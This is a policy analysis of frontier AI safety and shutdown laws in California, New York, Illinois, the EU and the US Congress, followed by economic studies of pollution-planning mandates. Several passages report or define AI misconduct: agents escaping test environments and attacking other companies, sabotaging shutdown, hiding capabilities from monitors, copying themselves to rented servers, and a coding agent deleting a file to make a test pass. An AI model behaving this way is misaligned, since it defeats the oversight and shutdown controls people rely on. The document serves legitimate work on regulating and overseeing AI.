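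Qualified auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expect that financial auditors will often lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. Companies have until 1 January 2028, when the duties to write a framework and undergo an audit begin. From 1 January 2027, large developers will need a current disclosure statement on file with the state before they may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The statement covers only ownership, addresses and contact details, and the fine for failing to file one is $1,000 a day.

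### The European Union's duties and its voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not require developers to publish a framework. Its duty to reduce risk is broader than a duty to follow one's own plan, because a company cannot narrow it by promising less in the plan.

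A separate document, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, introduces the plan. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the European Commission, wrote its safety and security chapter, which sets out one way to meet the Article 55 duties. The code is voluntary, as the experts' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* explains, so a provider can refuse to sign it and show by other means that it complies with the Act. The European Commission notes that the chapter concerns only a small number of companies.

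IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that signatories must describe how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable and estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tiers. Both requirements go beyond the American laws. A company in California must define the capabilities it considers dangerous, but it need not say how much risk it would tolerate or when it expects its models to reach those capabilities. A forecast gives officials time to ask difficult questions before a model is ready for release and customers are waiting for it.

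The Commission has stronger powers over these companies than any of the three states has. Under Article 93 of the Act as adopted, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to add safeguards if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act sets maximum fines as a share of a company's worldwide turnover. However, the Commission does not approve plans before release, and it too must know enough to recognise a weak safeguard.

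The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### Three questions about each law

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Can a regulator reject a weak plan? | Does breaking the plan bring a penalty? | Must the plan cover shutdown? |
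|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | No; the state can penalise only a missing or incomplete one | Yes, up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | No; from January 2027 | No approval step, but a state office can make rules | Yes, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No |
| Illinois, Safety Measures Act | No; disclosure from January 2027, framework and audit from January 2028 | No; an auditor checks compliance | Yes, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No |
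| EU, AI Act and code | Yes for models released since August 2025; for older ones, from August 2027 | Partly; the Commission can ask for safeguards or withdrawal | Not in itself, since the code is voluntary, but breaching the Act can bring a fine | Article 55 does not mention it |

The entries for California are based on the penalty clause, which lets the Attorney General sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document". The clause would cover a framework that omits cybersecurity, but a framework that addresses all ten topics in an undemanding way seems to comply.

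None of the three state laws requires a plan to cover how the company would stop a deployed model, but a company that includes a shutdown procedure in its framework must follow it. The EU's power to demand a product's withdrawal from the market comes closer, but withdrawal is a legal step that may take weeks, and it doesn't ensure that the company has practised stopping inference in minutes. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions a stop button for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but not for general-purpose models as such.

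### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

Supporters of SB 53 see its openness as deliberate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned, proposed the principle of "trust but verify", and the legislature drew on it. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the principle into practice, with Scott Singer as lead writer.

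The argument begins with an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law like SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own risk management but requires them to disclose what they did. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. On this view, requiring plans can be worthwhile even if the first ones are mediocre, because the state can compare them and see what is missing.

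The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, reaches a similar conclusion, though the think tank usually favours light regulation. The paper calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Coglianese and Lazer make the same argument about unstable technology. It applies much better to safety tests for new capabilities than to the narrower task of halting inference.

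The "verify" half of the principle is weaker in the statute than in the theory. The Carnegie report says the approach empowers government bodies to check companies' claims, but Americans for Responsible Innovation found no systematic way for them to do so. Both are partly right, because the state receives documents it did not have before and can sue over false ones, but it can't send inspectors. The Carnegie report also acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Its contributors are well informed but close to the subject. The report discloses that one writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

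The report leaves California three choices that will affect how much the law can achieve. One is which companies to cover. The thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million are easy to check, but a company that matched the leading models using fewer operations would not be covered at all. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

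A state must also decide how detailed a framework should be. A vague one gives the Attorney General nothing to enforce, and a very detailed one may be out of date within months or lead companies to promise only what they are sure to deliver. *From Principles to Rules* advises keeping this duty fairly abstract, but that is harder to defend where practice has settled. A state could let companies choose their tests for biological risk and still require them to state plainly who can take a model offline and how quickly.

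California also has to decide how much information to collect about incidents. It needs enough to get early warnings, but a small office may miss an important report if it receives too many. The Carnegie report mentions models that have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Under SB 53's definition, a developer would have to report such a break-in only if it caused catastrophic harm, involved loss of control that injured or killed someone, or met the strict test for deception. The Carnegie report urges California to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, which would probably require a wider definition.

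### California's laws on outside auditors

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a LessWrong post, summarises two further California laws that deal with the people who do the checking. SB 813 creates independent verification organisations, outside bodies that the state approves to check a developer's safety practices. Hiring one is voluntary. If somebody later sues the developer over harm from its AI, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. The developer could use a good audit to argue that it had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could argue that the audit had missed something.

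SB 813 gives developers a modest incentive to be audited and keeps the courts involved. Full protection from lawsuits would make an audit much more attractive, but it would also encourage developers to look for a lenient auditor, and the courts could no longer correct the auditor's mistakes. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set the criteria for approving verifiers.

AB 1405 regulates auditors more widely. Starting in 2029, anyone who audits AI systems in California must join a state register and meet standards on independence and reporting. AB 1405 does not itself require any developer to have an audit, so California developers may still have no duty to hire an auditor when the register opens. Companies in Illinois will face compulsory audits a year before then.

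That could change soon. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, although lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws, and in November he proposed compulsory outside oversight, baseline safety standards and an emergency shutdown power (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Baseline standards would address SB 53's main weakness by letting a regulator measure a plan against something other than the company's own intentions.

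### Proposals in Congress

The United States has no federal plan requirement for frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, based on the three state laws and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The main proposals in Congress rely more on government control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, compares three of them, none of which had become law by early December 2026. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, have models evaluated and allow the government to block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards, so it mostly leaves the choice of safeguards to companies, as a management-based rule does, but it adds a government veto. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies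 to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, which would work like a performance-based rule if approval depended on test results. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, mixes several types of rule. It would place government evaluators inside companies and hold developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, a rule about the final harm. It would also let the government order limits on how fast capabilities grow, which is much more prescriptive.

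A federal law would not automatically replace state laws, and none of these bills would override stronger state rules. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states allow a company to meet certain state duties by complying with an equivalent federal standard. In California, this applies only to incident reporting. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits at least as strict as the state's own.

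### What the texts leave unknown

A statute shows what a company has to do, but not whether the company would have done it anyway. This matters a great deal for SB 53 because the leading developers had frameworks before the law existed. The text also doesn't show whether engineers consult the published framework when they decide to release a model or follow some other procedure. Two companies could publish the same paragraph on incident response even if one has a trained team on call and the other has nobody assigned to the job.

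Enforcement records may not show whether companies follow their plans either. If the Attorney General brings no cases, companies may be following their plans, or officials may be unable to detect that they aren't. The most useful evidence is also confidential. California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports from its public records law, and publishes only anonymised totals. The first totals are due from 1 January 2027.

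## What rules requiring a shutdown capability demand

In August 2024, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047. It would have required developers both to write a plan and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September, and SB 53, which the legislature passed a year later, kept only the plan requirement. Lawmakers in Montana, the European Union and Washington have since written or debated their own requirements for stop functions, and they disagree about who should be able to trigger a shutdown and what it should turn off.

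### SB 1047 and the copies it left out

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training began, the developer had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, lightly modified versions and copies built into other software.

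It made sense to include training, since a model can do damage while the company is still building and testing it. But the word "controlled" excluded weights that people had downloaded or stolen, and probably copies that a customer ran inside its own systems. The bill did not define control, so it was also unclear how it applied to a copy that a cloud company served on the developer's behalf. A separate duty partly covered that case by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the machines that a customer was using to train or run such a model. Two companies could therefore have stopped the same hosted service.

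The bill set no time limit beyond "promptly" and required no drill. It left other details to the developer's written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, and its requirements had to be objective enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had met them. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of following the protocol and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

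The two requirements supported each other because the protocol specified when to use the stop mechanism. The developer still wrote its own conditions for a shutdown and could have made them very hard to meet, although the bill's general duty to take reasonable care against critical harm would have limited how far it could go.

### What the objections were about

In his veto message, Newsom criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the use was risky.

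These objections concern the bill's coverage and barely address the stop function. They apply about as well to SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and was signed by Newsom a year later. SB 1047 contained heavier burdens than the shutdown duty, above all a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The shutdown duty may have failed only because it was in the same bill.

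The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticized the shutdown duty in August 2024, arguing that programmers would hesitate to build on an open model if its developer might switch it off. The final text did not give developers that power, because the shutdown duty covered only copies they controlled. But the duty to take reasonable care extended to derivatives, including those outside the developer's control. A cautious company might have responded by keeping its weights private, so Li had reason to worry about open models even though she was mistaken about the shutdown duty.

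### Montana and the European Union put the stop where AI is used

Newsom wanted rules to depend on where people use AI. In 2025, Montana's legislators considered a shutdown requirement of that kind in a bill called the Right to Compute Act. Most of the Act limits the state's power to restrict people's use of computers, but one section covers AI that controls critical infrastructure.

The first draft required anyone using AI to run such a facility to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. The operator also needed a risk management policy that included a way to keep the facility running without AI, and had to review and test the policy every year. The final Act, which Governor Greg Gianforte signed, dropped the shutdown requirement, the compulsory fallback, and the annual review and test. It requires only that the operator write a reasonable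 risk management policy after deploying the system, taking account of a recognised framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the operator prepared under federal requirements is enough. Descriptions of the Act as a shutdown law are therefore accurate only for the draft.

Coglianese and Lazer's theory offers some support for the change, since a dam and a gas pipeline need different precautions. But that variety is a reason to let operators choose their own methods, which the draft already did. It required a result, human control within a reasonable time, and did not specify any equipment.

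The European Union kept a stop requirement in its AI Act. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools and systems that help to run critical infrastructure, to design them so that people can oversee them. The person in charge must, among other things, be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Each system must be checked against the Act's requirements before it is sold, but for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, the supplier does the check itself.

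A system that must halt in a "safe state" needs more than an off switch. If AI is adjusting the pumps at a waterworks, cutting the AI's power might leave a valve open, whereas halting in a safe state would leave the pumps at a steady setting until a person takes over.

An Article 14 stop works on one system in one organisation. This is useful when the fault is local, because someone who understands the work can act without waiting for the developer. But if a thousand products rely on the same faulty general-purpose model, a thousand organisations have to notice the fault and stop their own systems. Many of those products won't count as high-risk, so they may have no stop button. Article 14 does not require the model's developer to be able to stop the model for everyone.

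These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a federal duty for developers in the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The text dated 13 July covers a company only if it meets three conditions. The company must operate a covered AI system or a system that incorporates one. It must offer the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Act exempts companies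 that provide the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The federal bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing market price of cloud computing. SB 1047 had a similar threshold but used prices from the start of training. The federal bill doesn't specify a date, so a model might lose coverage when prices fall, even if millions of people are still using it. For example, if a company used $150 million worth of computing and prices then halved, the cost would fall to $75 million, below the threshold.

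The revenue condition also has odd effects. A software company that earns enough from a product built on somebody else's model might be covered, and so might a cloud company that serves the model. A new developer would be exempt in its first year of sales, however capable its model. A company that publishes weights and offers no hosted service also seems to fall outside the law, so the bill leaves roughly the same gap as SB 1047. SB 1047 limited the duty to copies that the developer controlled. The federal bill has no such limit, even for companies that both publish weights and offer a hosted service, and these companies can't shut down every copy of a model whose weights they have published.

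### Four required actions and a graduated response

The bill would require each covered company to maintain the technical capability to

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the government identifies as a risk
- shut the technology down.

It does not explain how shutting a model down differs from stopping inference, and unlike SB 1047, it does not mention training. The duty to suspend particular users is the most demanding of the four in practice. Anthropic could not do this in June 2026, when it had to cut off everyone to exclude foreign nationals.

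*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as requiring companies to be able to throttle (slow down), suspend or shut down a model. In the bill's text, throttling is one of several graduated measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security must consider, but need not require, when writing the detailed rules. It is not among the four required actions. The graduated measures also include disabling one capability, reducing the model's computing power, and moving users to a backup system or an earlier version.

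This is a weakness, because a company that can only stop a model completely has a strong reason to hesitate. A hospital's software, for example, may depend on the same model as the program causing trouble. A company with an older version ready can act sooner and with less harm. The bill does tell the Secretary to consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

### What the bill leaves to rulemaking

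No company would be required to have these capabilities until the Department of Homeland Security issued a rule. The Secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to issue it within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and would have to act again every year. The department would also update the definitions of covered companies and technology annually, weighing the burden on small businesses, the national security risks and how companies release their weights. In principle, it could close the gap for open-weight models or adjust the $100 million threshold without a new law.

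Yearly revision addresses the worry that fixed rules go out of date, but it also means that the text alone does not show how strict the law would be. The bill sets no maximum time for stopping a model and does not settle whether a company must also halt programs that an AI agent has already started on other people's machines. The Secretary would have to publish voluntary standards as guidance for shutting a model down, but only after 180 days, three months after the compulsory rule would be due.

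The bill also does not require any test of the capability before an emergency. A company must "maintain" it, but need not hold a drill, certify that it works or admit an inspector. The department could use its powers to investigate and demand documents if it suspected that a company had no working switch, and it might try to include drills in its rule. The bill obliges the government to check only after an emergency order, when a defective switch would already have failed. That check can be an audit, an on-site inspection or a review of technical records.

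A clause near the end makes this worse. A technical defect that leads to a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This is reasonable for a late form, but a company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a software fault might also escape any fine by repairing the fault within that time. If the company never tests its switch, it will not discover the fault before the emergency, so the 30 days will not start until then.

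### Incidents that trigger reports and orders

The bill defines a covered incident much more broadly than SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. There are four kinds, and all must occur outside structured testing:

| Covered incident | Must anyone suffer harm? |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it | No |
| Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Yes |
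| The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No |
| Loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend | No |

Companies would have to report each incident to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. Because three of the four kinds of incident need not involve harm, the government would learn about near misses that a developer in California does not have to report.

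The bill's definition of loss of control may be too broad. Its examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions, subverts a monitor or gets access to its own weights without permission, but the definition isn't limited to these. A coding agent that deletes a file to make a test pass is also pursuing a goal nobody intended. Read literally, the bill might require companies to report thousands of trivial episodes like this, and officials could miss a serious one.

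The exclusion for testing creates uncertainty in the other direction. Lieu's office cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems. The bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so a model that has escaped is arguably no longer being tested. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, and a company could argue that the whole incident was part of such testing.

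### Emergency orders, appeals and fines

If the Secretary determines that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary may order the company to take proportionate action. The company must also, as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and technical records, tell operators and users how the order may affect them, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, though it also leaves a dangerous model in existence.

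The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. A company that used the full 48 hours could therefore wait a week for an answer. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

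The general penalty is up to $2 million for each day of a violation, rising to up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. Before imposing a fine, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing, and must consider its good faith and past conduct. Both penalties are far larger than the $1 million per violation in SB 53. A company at the bill's minimum of $500 million in annual revenue from its technology earns about $1.4 million a day from it, so even the general fine could exceed that.

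Fines would put less pressure on a large developer. Suppose that a model earns its developer $50 million a day in profit (an invented figure) and the government orders a complete shutdown. Obeying costs the company $50 million a day, and defying the order costs at most $20 million in fines:

$50 million − $20 million = $30 million a day

If fines were the only sanction, the company would be better off paying them. For any model that earns more than $20 million a day, or about $7.3 billion a year, the government would have to rely on the threat of a court order, which the bill lets the Attorney General seek, and on the damage to the company's reputation. A court can act quickly in an emergency, but perhaps not within the hours when a shutdown is needed.

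### California returns to the idea

Newsom changed his mind two years after the veto and signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September 2026. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he was responding to public alarm at several incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had left their test environments and attacked other companies online.

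The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise whether certain changes in the law would be feasible and effective. It does not itself require any developer to build a shutdown mechanism. One of the changes would require a "kill switch" for frontier models and have an independent verification organisation check continually that it works. SB 1047 had no check this specific, and the federal bill has none before an emergency. The agency also had to consider placing verifiers inside companies' laboratories, having them check the companies' safety frameworks, and requiring companies to report more kinds of loss of control.

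The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on it, among them the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the report's proposals. Companies would need containment protocols for shutting down their models, an outside party would verify them, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI in designing its own successors.

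Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down in an emergency. This improves on a duty merely to have the capability, but its value depends on what the demonstration includes. Stopping a spare copy in a laboratory is harmless but proves little, because failures are more likely outside the laboratory, where copies may be running on a cloud company's machines or engineers may need approval from an absent manager. A live drill would reveal these problems, but it would also cut off real customers, at least briefly.

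California could use its own shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, while the federal bill would let the Secretary act without waiting for a refusal. California's version leaves the first decision to the people who know the system best, but an agency that has to show the company has refused may lose time while the company is still discussing what to do.

Reliable verification requires an independent verifier. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to get more work. An auditor in that position might be reluctant to report a failed drill. The panel suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. It also wanted companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which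 would give the state a better chance of using its shutdown power in time.

These are still only recommendations. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

| Rule or proposal | Who must be able to stop it | What stops | Who can order a stop | Proof needed before an emergency |
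|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developer; operators of large computing clusters | Training, and copies the developer controls | Developer, under its own protocol | Yearly audit of compliance, but no drill |
| Montana, first draft (2025) | Infrastructure operator | The AI's control of the facility | Operator | Yearly test of the risk policy |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | Supplier builds the stop; the organisation using the system operates it | One high-risk system | The person overseeing it | Supplier's check before sale |
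| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed 2026) | Covered company | Inference, access or the whole system | Company; Secretary of Homeland Security after an incident | None in the text |
| California recommendations (2026) | Developers of large systems | The model | Company; the state if the company refuses | Demonstration and outside verification |

### The dispute over who decides, what stops and when

Even some people who follow AI risk closely criticize shutdown powers. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), a Lawfare article from October, argues that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who orders a shutdown, what it turns off and when it is justified. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act made their case in July, before the article appeared, but they and their bill address each point to some degree.

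Lieu argues that the federal government needs clear authority and a clear process for shutting down rogue models. His office points out that in June the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The bill gives the decision to one named official, who must consult two others and report to Congress afterwards. That process is clear enough. Whether this official should have the power is a harder question, because no judge or independent technical body has to agree that an incident took place before the order binds the company. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models shows that the government can have unrelated disputes with a developer, and a future Secretary might be tempted to treat a minor malfunction as a loss of control. Requiring a judge to approve the order within a day or two, while it remains in force, would reduce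 that risk without delaying the shutdown.

Under the sponsors' graduated framework, what gets switched off is supposed to depend on the severity of the incident. Shutting a system down is technically harder than it sounds. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, point out that people can interrupt an AI system at many levels, including a single chip, a whole data centre, a network connection or a user's account. A different organisation may control each level, and it may not be the developer. Blocking an account or an internet address may be enough to stop a criminal misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several companies to act together.

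An order to the developer alone might not stop an incident. If an agent has copied itself to rented servers, the server company has to cut it off. Under the federal bill, the Secretary can order that company to act only if it too is a covered entity involved in the incident. SB 1047 went further by requiring large computing clusters to have their own shutdown capability. Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to work out where an incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, and whom to contact. Officials would need to prepare much of this before an emergency, including an up-to-date list of who runs which systems and a way to reach them at night. A plan requirement could produce that information, but none of the bills clearly requires it.

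Under the bill, the Secretary can issue an emergency order only once an incident "has occurred". However, a small, harmless deviation from instructions could count as a loss of control and allow an order, with only the requirement of proportionality to restrain the Secretary. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, praised it for letting the government act when a model "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses similar words only in the passage on graduated capabilities that the Secretary must consider, not in the emergency power itself.

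Lieu's office cites the June order against Anthropic, but that order responded to a weakness in a safeguard, which is not a covered incident unless the model has also done something on the bill's list. Even if the bill had been in force, the Secretary would probably have had to wait for an incident or use the export law again.

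## Statistical studies of laws that require plans

Plan requirements were common in American industry long before any legislature applied them to AI. Since about 1990, states and federal agencies have required thousands of factories, food plants and other workplaces to write plans for reducing pollution or injuries, and economists have used the records to test whether the plans worked. Most find modest improvements, but firms supplied many of the figures themselves, and plan requirements often took effect alongside other measures that could explain the results.

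### Toxic chemicals in fourteen states

In the 1990s, fourteen states adopted laws similar to the Massachusetts toxics law. Each manufacturing plant had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing the risk from toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants over several years and compared changes at plants under these laws with changes at plants elsewhere.

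Releases of toxic chemicals fell more at plants subject to planning laws than at other plants. Plants under these laws were also more likely to carry out source reduction, which means creating less of a pollutant instead of treating it afterwards. This second result suggests that planning changed how some plants worked.

The size of the effect is less clear. Coglianese and Nash report an early version of Bennear's estimate, in which factories under the laws cut toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable factories did. They do not say over what period. For scale, the factories studied in Bui and Kapon's *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior* (2011) released an average of about 197,000 pounds a year each. But releases varied so much between those factories that the standard deviation was more than six times the average. A few very large polluters could therefore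 account for much of a fall measured in pounds while the typical factory changed little.

A more basic problem is that the figures come from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which factories report their own releases. Bui (2011) points out in *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* that regulators cannot confirm that the reports are accurate. Inaccurate reports do not ruin the comparison if the errors stay the same. If every factory leaves out a fifth of its releases every year, for example, the percentage fall is still correct. The comparison goes wrong if a planning law changes how factories report. A factory that has to trace a chemical through its plant may discover leaks it had never counted. Its reported releases then rise although its real ones have not, and the law looks less effective than it is. A factory that fears closer attention may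 report less than before, which makes the law look more effective.

Factories can also legally drop out of the figures, because they have to report a chemical only if they make or use more than a threshold amount of it. In an invented example, the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, and a factory uses 10,500 pounds, releases a fifth of it, and reports 2,100 pounds. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and still releases a fifth, or 1,980 pounds, but it no longer has to report. Its recorded releases fall by 2,100 pounds, although its real releases fall by only 120. Bennear also examined whether plants under the planning laws reported fewer chemicals, which is one way to look for such cases.

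The fourteen states chose to pass these laws, and they may have differed from the others in ways that affected pollution. For example, factories with cleaner methods may prefer to locate in states with stricter environmental policies. Bui and Kapon also count 48 states that had adopted some kind of pollution prevention programme, such as free technical advice or grants, by May 1991. Bennear's comparison is therefore mostly between states that required plans and states that did something else. If the planning states also gave factories more advice, the advice may have caused some of the improvement.

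Bennear argued that a planning law can work by changing how managers make decisions inside the factory or by leading factories and the regulator to share information. Supporters of the Massachusetts law hoped it would change decisions by making managers look for savings. If it works that way, factories will mostly make improvements that pay for themselves.

How long the effect lasts is uncertain. Some participants in Coglianese and Nash's workshop expected the largest gains to come late, because what a factory learns from planning takes time to reach its designers and may have to wait for the next product line. Bui suggests that gains could fade because some factories may have cut pollution to head off stricter regulation, and had less reason to continue after several years without any.

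### What else the states offered

Bui and Kapon examine pollution prevention programmes in general, including those in states with toxics laws, and break them down into six features. A plan requirement is not one of the six, so their paper cannot directly confirm Bennear's result, but it helps to show what the measures that accompany planning laws can do by themselves.

Bui and Kapon followed 6,486 factories that reported their releases every year from 1988 to 2003. Using the different dates on which states adopted their programmes, they estimate that adoption cut a factory's annual releases by 11–15%. To check that this was not a trend already under way, they repeated the analysis as if each state had adopted its programme one to four years earlier. They found no effect at the false dates, which supports the result.

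They then estimated the effect of each feature except awards, which too few states gave. The right-hand column leaves out chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act, a federal law that mostly requires factories to meet technology standards.

| Feature of the state programme | All reported releases | Chemicals outside the Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical assistance, such as hotlines and visits | No clear change | Down about 20% |
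| Educational outreach, such as seminars | No clear change | No clear change |
| Grants | No clear change | No clear change |
| Fees for filing pollution reports | Up about 22% | No clear change |
| Penalties for failing to report | Down about 23% | No clear change |

The threat of penalties worked almost entirely on chemicals regulated under the Clean Air Act and had no clear effect on the others. Bui and Kapon think this is because regulators can check reports on Clean Air Act chemicals more easily. For the other chemicals, a factory ran little risk of being caught.

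The rise in reported releases after states introduced filing fees probably came from changes in reporting rather than more pollution. Bui suggests that factories reported more because they expected regulators to read the reports more carefully, and over-reporting is less likely to get a factory into trouble than under-reporting. Grants may have had a similar effect at first, perhaps because factories spent the first grants on measuring their pollution better. In a version of the analysis that allows effects to change over time, reported releases rose by about 12% when a state began giving grants but fell below their original level within four years, so looking at only the first two years would have made grants appear to increase pollution.

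Technical assistance greatly reduced releases of chemicals that other laws did not regulate. Many factories apparently did not know how to cut these releases and did so once someone showed them how. This supports the assumption behind the Massachusetts law that ignorance is an obstacle, but it also means a state might get much of the benefit by sending advisers instead of requiring plans.

Factories also learned from one another. Adopting a programme cut total releases by about 28% in states that did so before 1990, but had no clear effect in states that did so after 1990. Bui and Kapon found that factories in the late states improved when more of their industry was in states that already had programmes, and that being in the same industry mattered more than being nearby. If plans spread between factories in the same way, Bennear's comparison group also benefited from the planning laws, and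 her estimate is too low.

Only about 8% of the paper's yearly records come from before a state adopted its programme, because the usable data begin in 1988 and 27 states already had programmes before 1990. The strongest estimates, which are for states that adopted early, therefore depend on very few years of data from before adoption. The sample is also limited to factories that stayed open and kept reporting for all 16 years. In states that set a numerical target for cutting pollution, total releases were about 16% higher after adoption and 32% higher after the target date. Bui and Kapon call this result "unexpected and difficult to explain", and it disappears when they exclude chemicals covered by the Clean Air Act.

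An earlier draft shows how much an estimate can depend on having a comparison group. In January 2011, Bui estimated that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 had cut the average factory's releases by 65–76%. But the Act applied to every factory from the same year, so the estimate could not separate its effect from that of other national changes after 1990. By November, Bui and Kapon had replaced it with a comparison of states that received more and less federal money under the programme. They found that each additional $100,000 a state received cut its average factory's releases by 1–1.5%.

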